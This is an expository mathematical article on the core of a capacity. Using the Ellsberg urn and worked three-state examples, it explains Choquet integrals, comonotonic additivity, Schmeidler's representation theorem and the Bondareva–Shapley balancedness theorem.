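# The core of a capacity: how balancedness, exactness and supermodularity link Choquet integrals to sets of probability measures

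## Capacities, sets of probability measures and the core

A capacity, like a probability, gives every event a weight between 0 and 1 and never gives an event less weight than another event it contains. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive, so the weight of two mutually exclusive events taken together may be more or less than the sum of their separate weights. Economists use capacities mainly to describe the beliefs of a person who knows too little to settle on a single probability distribution. The core of a capacity is the set of ordinary probability measures that give every event at least as much weight as the capacity does. The core links two descriptions of uncertainty, a single non-additive function and a set of additive ones, and the theory is largely about how much information is lost in going from one to the other.

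### An urn with an unknown mixture

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If we draw one ball at random, the probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 minus the probability of black.

The urn comes from the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, discussed situations where many reasonable people make choices from which no observer could infer probabilities, even approximately. The difficulty arises before anyone bets, because the probabilities have different grounds. Symmetry might suggest 1/3 for black, the same as for red, but red's 1/3 comes from a count of the balls, while black's comes from having no reason to think black more or less likely than the third colour.

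An alternative is to keep every probability measure that fits the information. Written in the order red, black, yellow, these are the measures (1/3, t, 2/3 − t), with t anywhere between 0 and 2/3. (Only 61 compositions of the urn are possible, from no black balls to 60. But a person who is unsure which of them holds may average over them, and the averages fill in the whole range of t.) Each event then has a smallest and a largest probability:

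| Event | Smallest probability | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle column, black and yellow each get 0 but "black or yellow" gets 2/3, which is impossible for a probability measure. The column still records the evidence accurately, since 60 balls are known to be black or yellow, but none is known to be black and none is known to be yellow.

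### Capacity, conjugate, core

A state is one way the world could be (here, the colour of the ball), and Ω is the set of all states, which we take to be finite for now. An event is a set of states. A capacity is a function ν on events with ν(∅) = 0, ν(Ω) = 1, and ν(A) ≤ ν(B) whenever B contains A. It is additive if ν(A∪B) = ν(A) + ν(B) for all disjoint A and B, and an additive capacity is a probability measure. Grabisch (2016), in *Remarkable polyhedra related to set functions, games and capacities*, also requires ν(Ω) = 1, whereas Marinacci and Montrucchio (2003), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity*, do not fix ν(Ω).

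The middle column of the table is a capacity. The right-hand column is its conjugate, the capacity

ν̄(A) = 1 − ν(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ is the complement of A, the set of states outside it. For black, the complement is "red or yellow", which has weight 1/3, so the conjugate is 2/3. Taking the conjugate twice leads back to ν, and a probability measure is its own conjugate.

The core of ν is the set of probability measures that dominate it:

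core(ν) = {p : p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A}.

The definition mentions lower bounds only, but upper bounds come with it. Take any p in the core and any event A. Since p is additive, p(A) = 1 − p(Aᶜ). Since p is in the core, p(Aᶜ) ≥ ν(Aᶜ). Hence p(A) ≤ 1 − ν(Aᶜ) = ν̄(A), and so

ν(A) ≤ p(A) ≤ ν̄(A) for every event A.

Conversely, a probability measure that is at most ν̄ on every event is at least ν on every event. As Marinacci and Montrucchio put it, the core consists of the additive functions "sandwiched" between ν and its conjugate. If ν is itself a probability measure p, then ν and its conjugate are equal and the core is {p}, one of the basic facts in the appendix to *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024).

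Every measure p in the core of the urn's capacity satisfies p(red) ≥ 1/3 and p(black or yellow) ≥ 2/3. The two probabilities must sum to 1, and the bounds already do, so both hold with equality and red gets exactly 1/3. The other inequalities then hold automatically, and black can have any share t of the remaining 2/3. The core is therefore the set of measures (1/3, t, 2/3 − t) with 0 ≤ t ≤ 2/3, which is the set that produced the capacity.

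The core matched the starting set partly because that set had no gaps. If the set had contained only the two extreme measures, t = 0 and t = 2/3, the smallest probabilities would have been the same, and the core would still have been the whole range of t. The capacity records only the smallest probability of each event, and different sets of measures can share those values.

### The shape of the core

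With n states, a probability measure is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and each event imposes one linear inequality on the list. A non-empty core is therefore a bounded polytope, a convex figure with flat faces and finitely many corners. Its dimension is at most n − 1, as Grabisch notes, because the numbers must sum to 1.

The core of a capacity on three states can be drawn inside an equilateral triangle of height 1 whose corners represent the states. Each point in the triangle represents a probability measure, and the probability of a state is the point's distance from the side opposite that state's corner. The three distances always sum to 1. A lower bound on the probability of a single state removes a strip along the side opposite its corner. A lower bound on a pair of states is an upper bound on the remaining state, so it cuts off that state's corner parallel to the opposite side.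 There are at most six cuts, in three directions, and the core is the region that remains. It may be empty, and it has at most six corners.

In the urn, one cut keeps the points at height 1/3 or more towards the red corner, and another keeps the points at height 1/3 or less. Together they leave the line segment at height 1/3, parallel to the side that joins black and yellow. Its ends are (1/3, 0, 2/3), an urn with no black balls, and (1/3, 2/3, 0), an urn with no yellow balls.

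Examples throughout will use a symmetric family of capacities on three states. For numbers 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1, let S(a, b) be the capacity that gives a to each single state, b to each pair and 1 to Ω. Its conjugate is S(1 − b, 1 − a). A probability measure in the core gives each pair at least b, and so gives each single state at most 1 − b. The core therefore consists of the probability measures that give every state a probability between a and 1 − b. For S(0.2, 0.5), these bounds are 0.2 and 0.5, and the core is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

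Other members of the family can have an empty core even when they are superadditive, meaning that the capacity of a union of disjoint events is at least the sum of their capacities. Superadditivity looks like a sensible requirement on cautious beliefs, and Marinacci and Montrucchio use S(0, 5/6) as an example of a capacity that satisfies it. The core of S(0, 5/6) is empty because a probability measure in it could give each of the three states at most 1/6, and the total would then be at most 1/2.

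S(0, 1), which gives 0 to single states and 1 to pairs, equals its own conjugate but is not a probability measure, and its core is also empty. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove that a capacity ν equal to its conjugate ν̄ must be additive if its core is non-empty, because any p in the core lies between ν and ν̄ and so equals both.

### Coalitions and evidence

The older interpretation of the core comes from cooperative game theory, where the elements of Ω are players, a set of players is a coalition, and ν(A) is the amount that coalition A can secure on its own. Grabisch describes a member of the core as a payment vector that divides the whole of ν(Ω) among the players and gives every coalition at least what it could secure alone. When ν is a capacity, the total is 1 and each player receives at least ν of that player alone, so no payment is negative and the payment vector is a probability measure.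 Radul (2026), in *On exact capacities*, uses both interpretations, treating a capacity as a monotone cooperative game whose core elements are probability measures.

Read this way, the urn is a game in which Red can earn 1/3 alone, while Black and Yellow can earn nothing separately and 2/3 together. A division that no coalition can improve on must give Red exactly 1/3, and Black and Yellow may split the rest however they like. In S(0, 5/6), every division gives some pair of players at most 2/3 in total, but that pair could earn 5/6 on its own, so the core is empty, meaning that no agreement is stable.

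On the belief reading, ν(A) is the least probability that the evidence supports for A, and the core contains every probability measure compatible with those lower bounds. An empty core means that the bounds contradict one another. For example, no probability measure gives each pair of states a probability of at least 5/6.

A second version of the belief reading does not assume that a true probability lies behind the bounds. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, explain it with an example of the economist David Schmeidler's. One coin has been tested extensively and is known to be fair, while nothing is known about another. A person with ordinary probabilities would probably assign 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails for both coins, which would leave out the difference in confidence. A capacity can represent that difference by assigning 0.5 to each side of the tested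 coin and, say, 0.4 to each side of the other. In this version, the weights measure the person's willingness to bet. The untested coin's core contains every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6, but this set is derived from the weights, and the person need not have had it in mind. The starting point matters because a capacity that starts as betting weights can have an empty core, whereas one generated by a set of measures cannot, since all of those measures lie in its core.

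The ideas in this section came from three areas of research. Capacities began in potential theory, the mathematics of gravitational and electric fields. The Newtonian capacity of a body is roughly the charge it holds at a fixed potential. In *Theory of capacities*, Choquet (1954) set out to determine whether two extensions of Newtonian capacity, one approximating a set from inside and the other from outside, agree on every Borel subset of three-dimensional space. Borel sets are those one can build from simple sets by countably many steps. To answer the question, he had to study non-additive set functions in general, including the conjugate.

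The core is usually credited to two game theorists, Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* names both, while Grabisch writes that Gillies introduced the idea and Shapley studied it. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, disputes this and holds that Shapley's 1955 paper first defined the core, not Gillies's work of 1953 and 1959. Since Gillies's 1953 work came before Shapley's paper, the disagreement is presumably over what counts as a definition.

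In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989), Schmeidler, who had worked on cooperative games, derived non-additive beliefs from axioms about choice. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer had already proposed non-additive degrees of belief in 1967 and 1976, but Gilboa and Marinacci observe that most of the literature that followed them did not deal with decisions. Schmeidler wanted a theory of decision, so he needed a way to compute expected values from a capacity, and he used the one Choquet had supplied.

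### Three questions and an order of strength

The core of a capacity can be empty, as it is for S(0, 5/6). The capacities with a non-empty core are the balanced ones, which satisfy a particular finite list of linear inequalities.

A capacity ν is exact if, for every event A, the smallest value of p(A) over the core is ν(A). An exact capacity can therefore be recovered from its core. A capacity with a non-empty core need not be exact. In the core of S(0, 0.6), no state has a probability above 0.4, so every state has at least 0.2, although the capacity gives it 0. This is not a problem if S(0, 0.6) describes a game, since players may well get more than they could secure alone. If it describes what the evidence supports, however, its bounds on single states are lower than they should be, because its bounds on pairs imply higher ones.

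Does the core give back the integral? Suppose that a payoff function assigns a number to each state. One way to value it is the Choquet integral, an expected value for capacities that ranks the states by payoff and weights each step up in payoff by the capacity of the states that reach it. Another is the lower expectation, the smallest ordinary expected value over the measures in the core. The two agree for every payoff function exactly when ν is supermodular:

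ν(A∪B) + ν(A∩B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B.

Many authors call such a capacity convex or 2-monotone. An equivalent condition is that a new state adds at least as much weight to an event as to any smaller event inside it. In the urn, for example, yellow adds nothing to the empty event but adds 2/3 to black.

The strongest condition concerns the internal make-up of a capacity. Every capacity has a unique mass function m, a set of numbers m(A) such that ν(B) is the sum of m(A) over all subsets A of B. When none of these numbers is negative, ν is a belief function. The urn's capacity is one, with mass 1/3 on red, mass 2/3 on the pair {black, yellow} and none anywhere else. For finitely many states the four conditions line up:

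belief function ⇒ supermodular ⇒ exact ⇒ balanced.

*Robust optimization with belief functions* (2023) proves that belief functions are supermodular. *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) calls it well known that supermodular games are exact and therefore balanced, and Radul states the same implications for capacities.

The converse of each implication is false. S(0, 0.6) is balanced but not exact. S(0, 1/2) is supermodular, but it is not a belief function because its three pairs each have mass 1/2, so Ω must have mass −1/2 for the total to be 1. On three states, exactness and supermodularity are equivalent, so no member of the family is exact but not supermodular. Such an example needs at least four states.

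## How the Choquet integral works

The Choquet integral extends a capacity ν from events to payoff functions. A payoff function f assigns a number f(ω) to each state ω, and the integral ∫ f dν assigns a single number to f. This number is the expected value of f when ν is a probability measure, but the integral exists for every capacity, even one with an empty core.

### Adding up by levels

An ordinary expected value can be computed state by state or level by level. Suppose a variable takes the values 2, 1 and 0 in three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The state-by-state sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.3. The level-by-level sum adds the probability that the value is at least 1, which is 0.8, to the probability that it is at least 2, which is 0.5, and also gives 1.3. The two methods agree because probabilities are additive.

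König (2003), in *The (Sub/Super)Additivity Assertion of Choquet*, describes a choice between cutting the area under a graph into vertical or horizontal strips. Horizontal strips were in the spirit of Lebesgue's original construction of the integral, which later textbooks largely abandoned. Choquet used them in section 48 of *Theory of capacities* for a problem about capacities, without intending to reform integration.

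The state-by-state method goes wrong with a capacity. Under S(0.2, 0.5), it values a sure payoff of 1 at only 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Grouping states with equal payoffs raises this value to 1, but increasing one state's payoff to 1.01 would then split the states into a single state and a pair, and the value would drop to 1.01 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.702. Under the level-by-level method, raising a payoff never lowers the value, because it can only enlarge the set of states that reach a given level, and a capacity never falls when an event grows.

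For S(0.2, 0.5) and the payoffs (2, 1, 0), the calculation runs as follows:

1. Rank the states from the highest payoff to the lowest: 1, 2, 3.
2. For each payoff above the lowest, find the states that pay at least that much. States 1 and 2 pay at least 1, and only state 1 pays 2.
3. Weight each step up in payoff by the capacity of the states that reach it. The step from 0 to 1 has weight 0.5, and the step from 1 to 2 has weight 0.2.
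4. Add the weighted steps to the lowest payoff: 0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

In general, number the states so that f(ω₁) ≥ f(ω₂) ≥ … ≥ f(ωₙ), and let Aᵢ be the set of the first i states. Then

∫ f dν = f(ωₙ) + Σ [f(ωᵢ) − f(ωᵢ₊₁)] ν(Aᵢ), with i running from 1 to n − 1.

If the integrand has the same value in two states, their order does not matter, because the step between them is zero. Besides ν(Ω), the formula uses only n − 1 of the 2ⁿ − 2 values needed to specify ν.

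We can also write the integral without ranking anything, as an area over all levels t:

∫ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ t) dt + ∫₋∞^0 [ν(f ≥ t) − 1] dt.

Here ν(f ≥ t) is the capacity of the set of states where the payoff is at least t, and the integrals on the right are ordinary. The second term accounts for negative payoffs. For (1, 0, −1), again with S(0.2, 0.5), only state 1 has a payoff of at least t when t is between 0 and 1, which contributes 0.2. When t is between −1 and 0, states 1 and 2 do, which contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. When t is below −1, all three states do, and the contribution is zero. The integral is −0.3, exactly 1 less than the integral of (2, 1, 0).

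That last fact determines the second term. Marinacci and Montrucchio prove that the formula above is the only extension of the integral for non-negative payoffs in which adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the integral. Valuing gains and losses separately and then subtracting does not have this property. The gain of 1 in state 1 and the loss of 1 in state 3 would each be valued at 0.2, so (1, 0, −1) would be worth 0. Adding a sure payoff of 1 would then raise the value by only 0.7.

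Write 1_A for the function that pays 1 in the states of A and 0 elsewhere, the indicator function of A. Its integral is ν(A), so the integral contains all the information in the capacity. Doubling every payoff doubles the integral, and changing each payoff by at most some amount changes the integral by at most that amount. Reversing the signs is less innocent, because it also reverses the ranking. The payoffs (−2, −1, 0) have the integral −2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = −1.3 under S(0.2, 0.5), not −0.7. The general rule, which Marinacci and Montrucchio prove, involves the conjugate:

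∫ (−f) dν = −∫ f dν̄.

In the example the conjugate is S(0.5, 0.8), and under it (2, 1, 0) has the integral 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

### One probability vector for each ranking

Collecting the terms of the sum by state instead of by step gives a second form of the same integral, which Oyama (2023), in *Choquet Integral*, sets beside the first:

∫ f dν = Σ f(ωᵢ) [ν(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ₋₁)], with i running from 1 to n and A₀ = ∅.

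The numbers in brackets are non-negative, since ν never falls as states are added, and they sum to ν(Ω) = 1, so they are probabilities. They form the marginal vector of the ranking, which lists how much each state adds to ν when the states are added one at a time, from the highest payoff to the lowest. For S(0.2, 0.5) and the ranking 1, 2, 3, the increases are 0.2, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The expected value of (2, 1, 0) under (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, as before.

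The same vector works for any other payoffs with the same ranking. For the payoffs (0, 1, 2), however, state 3 comes first, and the marginal vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The integral is again 0.7, whereas the old vector would have given 1.3. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) describes the integral as a linear expression up to a reordering of its arguments.

The urn's three colours have six rankings but only two marginal vectors. In the order red, black, yellow, the vector is (1/3, 0, 2/3) if black pays more than yellow and (1/3, 2/3, 0) if yellow pays more than black, wherever red ranks. Red always gets its known probability of 1/3. The remaining 2/3, whose split between black and yellow is unknown, goes entirely to whichever of those two colours pays less.

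With two states, the switch between vectors puts a kink in the curves that join pairs (x, y) of equal value. Suppose a bet on the untested coin, with 0.4 on each side, pays x on heads and y on tails. Its integral is 0.4x + 0.6y when x is larger and 0.6x + 0.4y when y is larger, so each curve has slope −2/3 where x > y and −3/2 where y > x. For the tested coin, with 0.5 on each side, the curves are straight lines. Marinacci and Montrucchio show that, with two states, the kink occurs exactly when the capacity is not additive.

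A marginal vector agrees with the capacity ν on every set in its own chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, as Grabisch notes, but it may give other events more or less than ν does. Under S(0, 0.6), the ranking 1, 2, 3 has the marginal vector (0, 0.6, 0.4). The events {2, 3} and {1, 3} both have capacity 0.6, but this vector gives them 1 and 0.4. It is outside the core because it gives {1, 3} less than its capacity.

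### When integrals add

The expected value of f + g is the expected value of f plus that of g. The Choquet integral is not additive in this way in general, and König regards this as the reason it never became the foundation of integration theory. Under S(0.2, 0.5), the payoffs (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) are each worth 0.7, for a total of 1.4. Their sum is a sure payoff of 2, which is worth 2. The total is lower because valuing the payoffs separately ignores that each hedges the other. Under the conjugate S(0.5, 0.8), the discrepancy has the opposite sign, since the payoffs are worth 1.3 each, for a total of 2.6, and their sum is still worth 2.

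Additivity survives for functions that offer no hedge. Two payoff functions f and g are comonotonic if

[f(s) − f(t)] [g(s) − g(t)] ≥ 0 for all states s and t,

so that they never rank two states in opposite ways. Ties are allowed, and a constant function is comonotonic with every function. For this reason comonotonicity does not pass along a chain of functions: (2, 1, 0) is comonotonic with (1, 1, 1), which is comonotonic with (0, 1, 2), but the two outer functions are not comonotonic with each other. Parker (1996), in *A Note on Comonotonic Additivity*, gives an equivalent condition in terms of sets. The functions are comonotonic exactly when all the sets {f ≥ a} and {g ≥ b}, taken together, form a single chain, each set containing or contained in every other. Two indicator functions, for instance, are comonotonic only if one event contains the other.

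The Choquet integral is additive over comonotonic functions f and g because one ranking of the states works for f, g and f + g. Let the states be ranked from the highest value of f + g to the lowest. If s comes before t, f cannot be lower in s than in t, because g would then have to be higher in s, which comonotonicity rules out. The same argument applies to g. The ranking therefore puts the values of all three functions in descending order, so their integrals are expected values under the same marginal vector, and expected values under one vector add. *Comonotonicity and Choquet integrals of Hermitian operators and their applications* (2016) gives essentially this reason, that comonotonic functions have the same weights while other functions in general do not.

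For example, (2, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 1) are comonotonic. Under S(0.2, 0.5), their Choquet integrals are 0.7 and 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The integral of their sum, (5, 4, 1), is 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.7.

Other facts about expected values, such as Jensen's inequality, carry over in the same way, as long as they involve only functions that rank the states alike. If φ is increasing and convex, then φ(f) ranks the states as f does, so the integral of φ(f) is at least φ of the integral of f. Marinacci and Montrucchio derive this inequality by replacing the capacity with an additive measure that agrees with it on the relevant chain.

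The Choquet integral can be additive even for functions that are not comonotonic. In the urn, a bet that pays 10 on red is worth 10/3 and a bet that pays 10 on yellow is worth 0. Holding both is worth 10/3, the sum of their separate values. (Oyama's slides give a strict inequality for this pair, but the two sides are equal with the capacity used there.) But bets of 10 on black and on yellow are worth 0 each and 20/3 together.

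No condition weaker than comonotonicity guarantees additivity for every capacity. Marinacci and Montrucchio report a proof by Bassanezi and Greco. Suppose that f is higher in s than in t, while g is higher in t than in s, and that the capacity assigns 1 to every event containing both s and t and 0 to every other event. The integral under this capacity is the lower of the payoffs in s and t, which is f(t) for f and g(s) for g. But f + g exceeds f(t) + g(s) in both states, so the integral of the sum is strictly larger than the sum of the integrals.

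### Schmeidler's representation theorem

Comonotonic additivity does more than describe the integral. Together with monotonicity, it singles the integral out among all possible ways of valuing payoffs. Let I be any rule that assigns a number to each payoff function, with I(1_Ω) = 1, and suppose that

- I(f) ≥ I(g) whenever f pays at least as much as g in every state;
- I(f + g) = I(f) + I(g) whenever f and g are comonotonic.

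Then ν(A) = I(1_A) is a capacity, and I(f) is the Choquet integral of f with respect to ν. The theorem is usually credited to Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986), whose abstract gives a version with continuity in place of monotonicity. The capacity is derived from the values of I on bets on single events rather than assumed, and Schmeidler's later theory of choice relies on this.

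Since f is comonotonic with itself, I(2f) = 2I(f), and the same argument gives I(af) = aI(f) for every positive rational a. Monotonicity implies that small changes in the payoffs make only small changes in I, so the rule extends to every positive real a.

The second part splits a payoff function into layers. For instance, the payoffs (2, 1, 0) are the sum of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the indicator functions of {1, 2} and {1}. Any non-negative payoff function is likewise a sum of layers, each a step in payoff multiplied by the indicator function of the states whose payoffs reach that level. These sets are nested, so the layers are comonotonic. As we add the layers one by one, each partial sum is comonotonic with the next layer because, as Parker shows, if f and g are each comonotonic with h, then so is f + g. Hence I of the payoff function is the sum of I over the layers, and I of each layer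 is its step times ν of its set. This sum is the Choquet integral. If some payoffs are negative, we add a constant large enough to make them all non-negative and subtract it at the end.

The theorem excludes some quite reasonable rules. For example, the lower expectation over the two measures (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) assigns 0.25 to (1, 0, 0) and 0.5 to (1, 1, 0), but 1 to their sum, (2, 1, 0). The two functions are comonotonic, so a Choquet integral that gave them these values would assign 0.75 to their sum. Therefore no capacity has this rule as its Choquet integral.

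The link between the integral and comonotonic functions predates Schmeidler. Marinacci and Montrucchio credit the additivity result to the French mathematician Claude Dellacherie, whose *Quelques commentaires sur les prolongements de capacités* (1971) is among the references in Schmeidler's paper. Parker attributes the characterisation itself to Dellacherie, to a 1977 paper by Bernd Anger and to Schmeidler, while *Aggregation functions for decision making* names Schmeidler as the first to give it. Parker's own result is that additivity over comonotonic functions is equivalent to additivity over the indicator functions of nested sets, provided that the rule is monotone and scales with the payoffs.

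### The integral never exceeds an expectation over the core

Suppose now that the core is not empty. For every payoff function f and every p in the core,

∫ f dν ≤ E_p(f) ≤ ∫ f dν̄,

where E_p(f) is the expected value of f under p. For the first inequality, compute both sides by levels. The lowest payoff f(ωₙ) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

E_p(f) − ∫ f dν = Σ [f(ωᵢ) − f(ωᵢ₊₁)] [p(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ)].

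Each step in payoff is non-negative because of the ranking, and each p(Aᵢ) − ν(Aᵢ) is non-negative because p is in the core. The second inequality follows from applying the result to −f and using the rule for reversed signs.

The converse also holds. If a probability measure p satisfies the first inequality for every payoff function, it satisfies it for every indicator function, so p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. The core is therefore the set of probability measures whose expected values are never below the Choquet integral.

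Since the first inequality holds for every p in the core, it holds for the one that gives f its smallest expected value. The Choquet integral is thus at most the lower expectation over the core. For four of the capacities met so far, the payoffs (2, 1, 0) give these values, with the urn's states in the order red, black, yellow:

| Capacity | Choquet integral | Smallest expected value over the core | Largest expected value over the core | Choquet integral for the conjugate |
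|---|---|---|---|---|
| urn | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| S(0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| S(0, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| S(0, 5/6) | 5/6 | core is empty | core is empty | 7/6 |

The difference formula explains the gap in the third row. The expected value would equal the integral only if a measure in the core gave exactly 0 to {1} and exactly 0.6 to {1, 2}, but every measure in that core gives {1} at least 0.2. In general, the integral equals the lower expectation when a single measure in the core matches the capacity on all the sets Aᵢ where the payoff steps down. Only supermodular capacities have such a measure for every payoff function.

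## Balancedness: when the core is not empty

Finding one measure in the core of a capacity proves that the core is non-empty. Adding up a few inequalities can prove that a core is empty, even though there are infinitely many measures to rule out. For example, the core of S(0, 5/6) is empty because the lower bounds on the probabilities of the three pairs of states add up to 2.5, but these probabilities must add up to exactly 2, since every state belongs to two pairs.

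Olga Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Lloyd Shapley in 1967 showed that when there are finitely many states and the core is empty, some weighted sum of the lower bounds produces a contradiction of this kind.

### Partitions with fractional membership

The sum works because every state has the same total weight in it. A balanced collection is a family of non-empty events A with positive weights λ(A) such that, for every state, the weights of the events containing it sum to 1.

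Every partition of Ω is a balanced collection with all weights equal to 1, since each state lies in exactly one block. On three states, the three pairs are not a partition, but they are balanced with weight 1/2 each. A balanced collection thus generalizes a partition by allowing a state's membership to be divided among several events. The weights need not be equal. On four states, the events {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} are balanced with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. State 1 belongs to the three pairs, and each other state belongs to one pair and the triple, so the weights sum to 1 for every state.

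*Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (Laplace Mermoud and Popoli, 2024) uses hypergraphs to express balancedness without fractions. We list events, with repetitions allowed, so that every state appears the same number of times, k. The weight of an event is the number of times it is listed, divided by k. In the four-state example, we list the triple twice and each pair once, so every state appears three times.

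Each balanced collection gives an inequality:

Σ λ(A) ν(A) ≤ 1, summing over the events A in the collection.

A capacity is balanced if it satisfies all of these inequalities. In a game, we can think of λ(A) as the fraction of the day that coalition A works together. Each player has one day to divide among coalitions, and the inequalities mean that the players can't earn more under any such timetable than the 1 they earn by all working together full time.

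If the core contains a measure p, the inequalities must hold. Since p(A) ≥ ν(A),

Σ λ(A) ν(A) ≤ Σ λ(A) p(A) = Σ p(ω) × (total weight of the events containing ω) = Σ p(ω) = 1.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The theorem adds the converse: for finitely many states, the core of ν is non-empty if and only if ν is balanced.

The proof uses linear programming, the minimisation or maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. Give each state ω a number x(ω), and write x(A) for the sum of these numbers over an event A. Now find the cheapest additive function that dominates ν:

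minimise x(Ω) subject to x(A) ≥ ν(A) for every non-empty event A.

The minimum is at least 1, because one of the constraints is x(Ω) ≥ ν(Ω) = 1. If it equals 1, any minimising x has total 1. Its entries are non-negative because x(ω) ≥ ν({ω}) ≥ 0, so x is a probability measure in the core. Conversely, any measure in the core achieves the value 1. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the minimum is 1.

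To bound the minimum from below, multiply each constraint by a weight λ(A) ≥ 0 and add them up. The left-hand side becomes a sum over states, in which x(ω) is multiplied by the total weight of the events containing ω. If that total is 1 for every state, the left-hand side is simply x(Ω), and we get x(Ω) ≥ Σ λ(A) ν(A). Looking for the best bound of this form is a second linear programme, the dual of the first:

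maximise Σ λ(A) ν(A) subject to λ(A) ≥ 0, with the weights of the events containing each state summing to 1.

The events with positive weight in a solution of these constraints form a balanced collection, and every balanced collection arises in this way. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the maximum equals the minimum as long as both programmes have a solution. Both do, because x(ω) = 1 for every state satisfies the first set of constraints, and weight 1 on Ω and 0 on every other event satisfies the second. So the minimum is 1 exactly when no balanced collection gives a sum above 1, which is the theorem's claim.

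For S(0, 5/6), the dominating function with the smallest total gives 5/12 to each state, for a total of 5/4. Giving each of the three pairs weight 1/2 yields 3 × 1/2 × 5/6 = 5/4, so no dominating function can have a smaller total. In the game, the players would need an extra 1/4 before any division could satisfy every pair.

Kroupa and Studený (2018), in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*, prove the result slightly differently, using a criterion for when a system of linear inequalities has a solution, but the two arguments have the same content. Both depend on Ω being finite. With infinitely many states, "additive" must be defined more carefully.

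### Why a finite list is enough

There are infinitely many choices of balancing weights, so the theorem does not yet give a finite test. Only the minimal balanced collections need checking, that is, those that contain no smaller balanced collection.

Suppose a collection with balancing weights λ contains a smaller balanced family with weights μ. We subtract tμ from λ, choosing t as large as possible without making any weight negative. This reduces the weight of at least one event to zero, so that event drops out. The multiple t is less than 1, because otherwise no weight would be left for the events outside the smaller family. Dividing the remaining weights by 1 − t makes them balanced again. The original weights are then a weighted average of two sets of balancing weights, each on fewer events, and the original inequality is the same weighted average of the inequalities for those two sets.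 Repeating the step leaves only minimal collections.

For example, the six proper events on three states, with weight 1/3 each, form a balanced collection because every state belongs to one single-state event and two pairs. The collection is not minimal. Its inequality is one third of the inequality for the three single states plus two thirds of the inequality for the three pairs.

A minimal collection has only one possible set of weights. If it had two, we could move along the line through them until some weight reached zero, and the remaining events would form a smaller balanced collection. The weights are therefore the unique solution of a linear system with one equation per state, so a minimal collection on n states has at most n events. There are finitely many minimal collections, so they give finitely many inequalities.

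There are five on three states, apart from the trivial collection {Ω}:

| Events | Weight of each | Condition on S(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 | 3a ≤ 1 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 1 | a + b ≤ 1 |
| {2}, {1, 3} | 1 | a + b ≤ 1 |
| {3}, {1, 2} | 1 | a + b ≤ 1 |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 1/2 | 3b/2 ≤ 1 |

S(0, 0.6) meets every condition, with 3b/2 = 0.9, so its core is non-empty. S(0, 0.7) fails the last condition because 3b/2 = 1.05, so its core is empty. The largest b for which S(0, b) has a non-empty core is 2/3, and the core then contains only the measure (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

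The symmetry of the family S(a, b) makes the condition a + b ≤ 1 redundant, since it follows from a ≤ 1/3 and b ≤ 2/3. For capacities in general, every inequality is needed. Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2022) state this for games, as the sharp form of the theorem, in *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections*. To show it for capacities, we choose any minimal collection other than {Ω} and start from the uniform probability measure. We lower the value of every event outside the collection, except ∅ and Ω, by a small amount, and raise the value of every event in the collection by a much smaller amount. The result is still a capacity. It violates the inequality of the chosen collection but satisfies all the others, because every other non-trivial minimal collection contains at least one of the lowered events.

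The inequalities also come in pairs. Replacing each event in a non-trivial minimal collection by its complement gives another minimal collection, as Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and Miranda (2025), in *On the set of balanced games*, note. The new weights are the old ones divided by their sum minus 1. From the three single states, whose weights sum to 3, we get the three pairs at weight 1/2. In terms of the conjugate ν̄, the inequality for the three pairs becomes

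ν̄({1}) + ν̄({2}) + ν̄({3}) ≥ 1,

so that the upper bounds on the states leave room for a total probability of 1.

### What superadditivity misses

S(0, 5/6) is superadditive, and the table shows which inequality it violates. If ν is superadditive, merging the blocks of a partition one at a time never lowers the total, so the values of ν on the blocks sum to at most ν(Ω) = 1. A superadditive capacity therefore satisfies the inequality for every partition. On three states, the only other inequality to check is the one for the three overlapping pairs.

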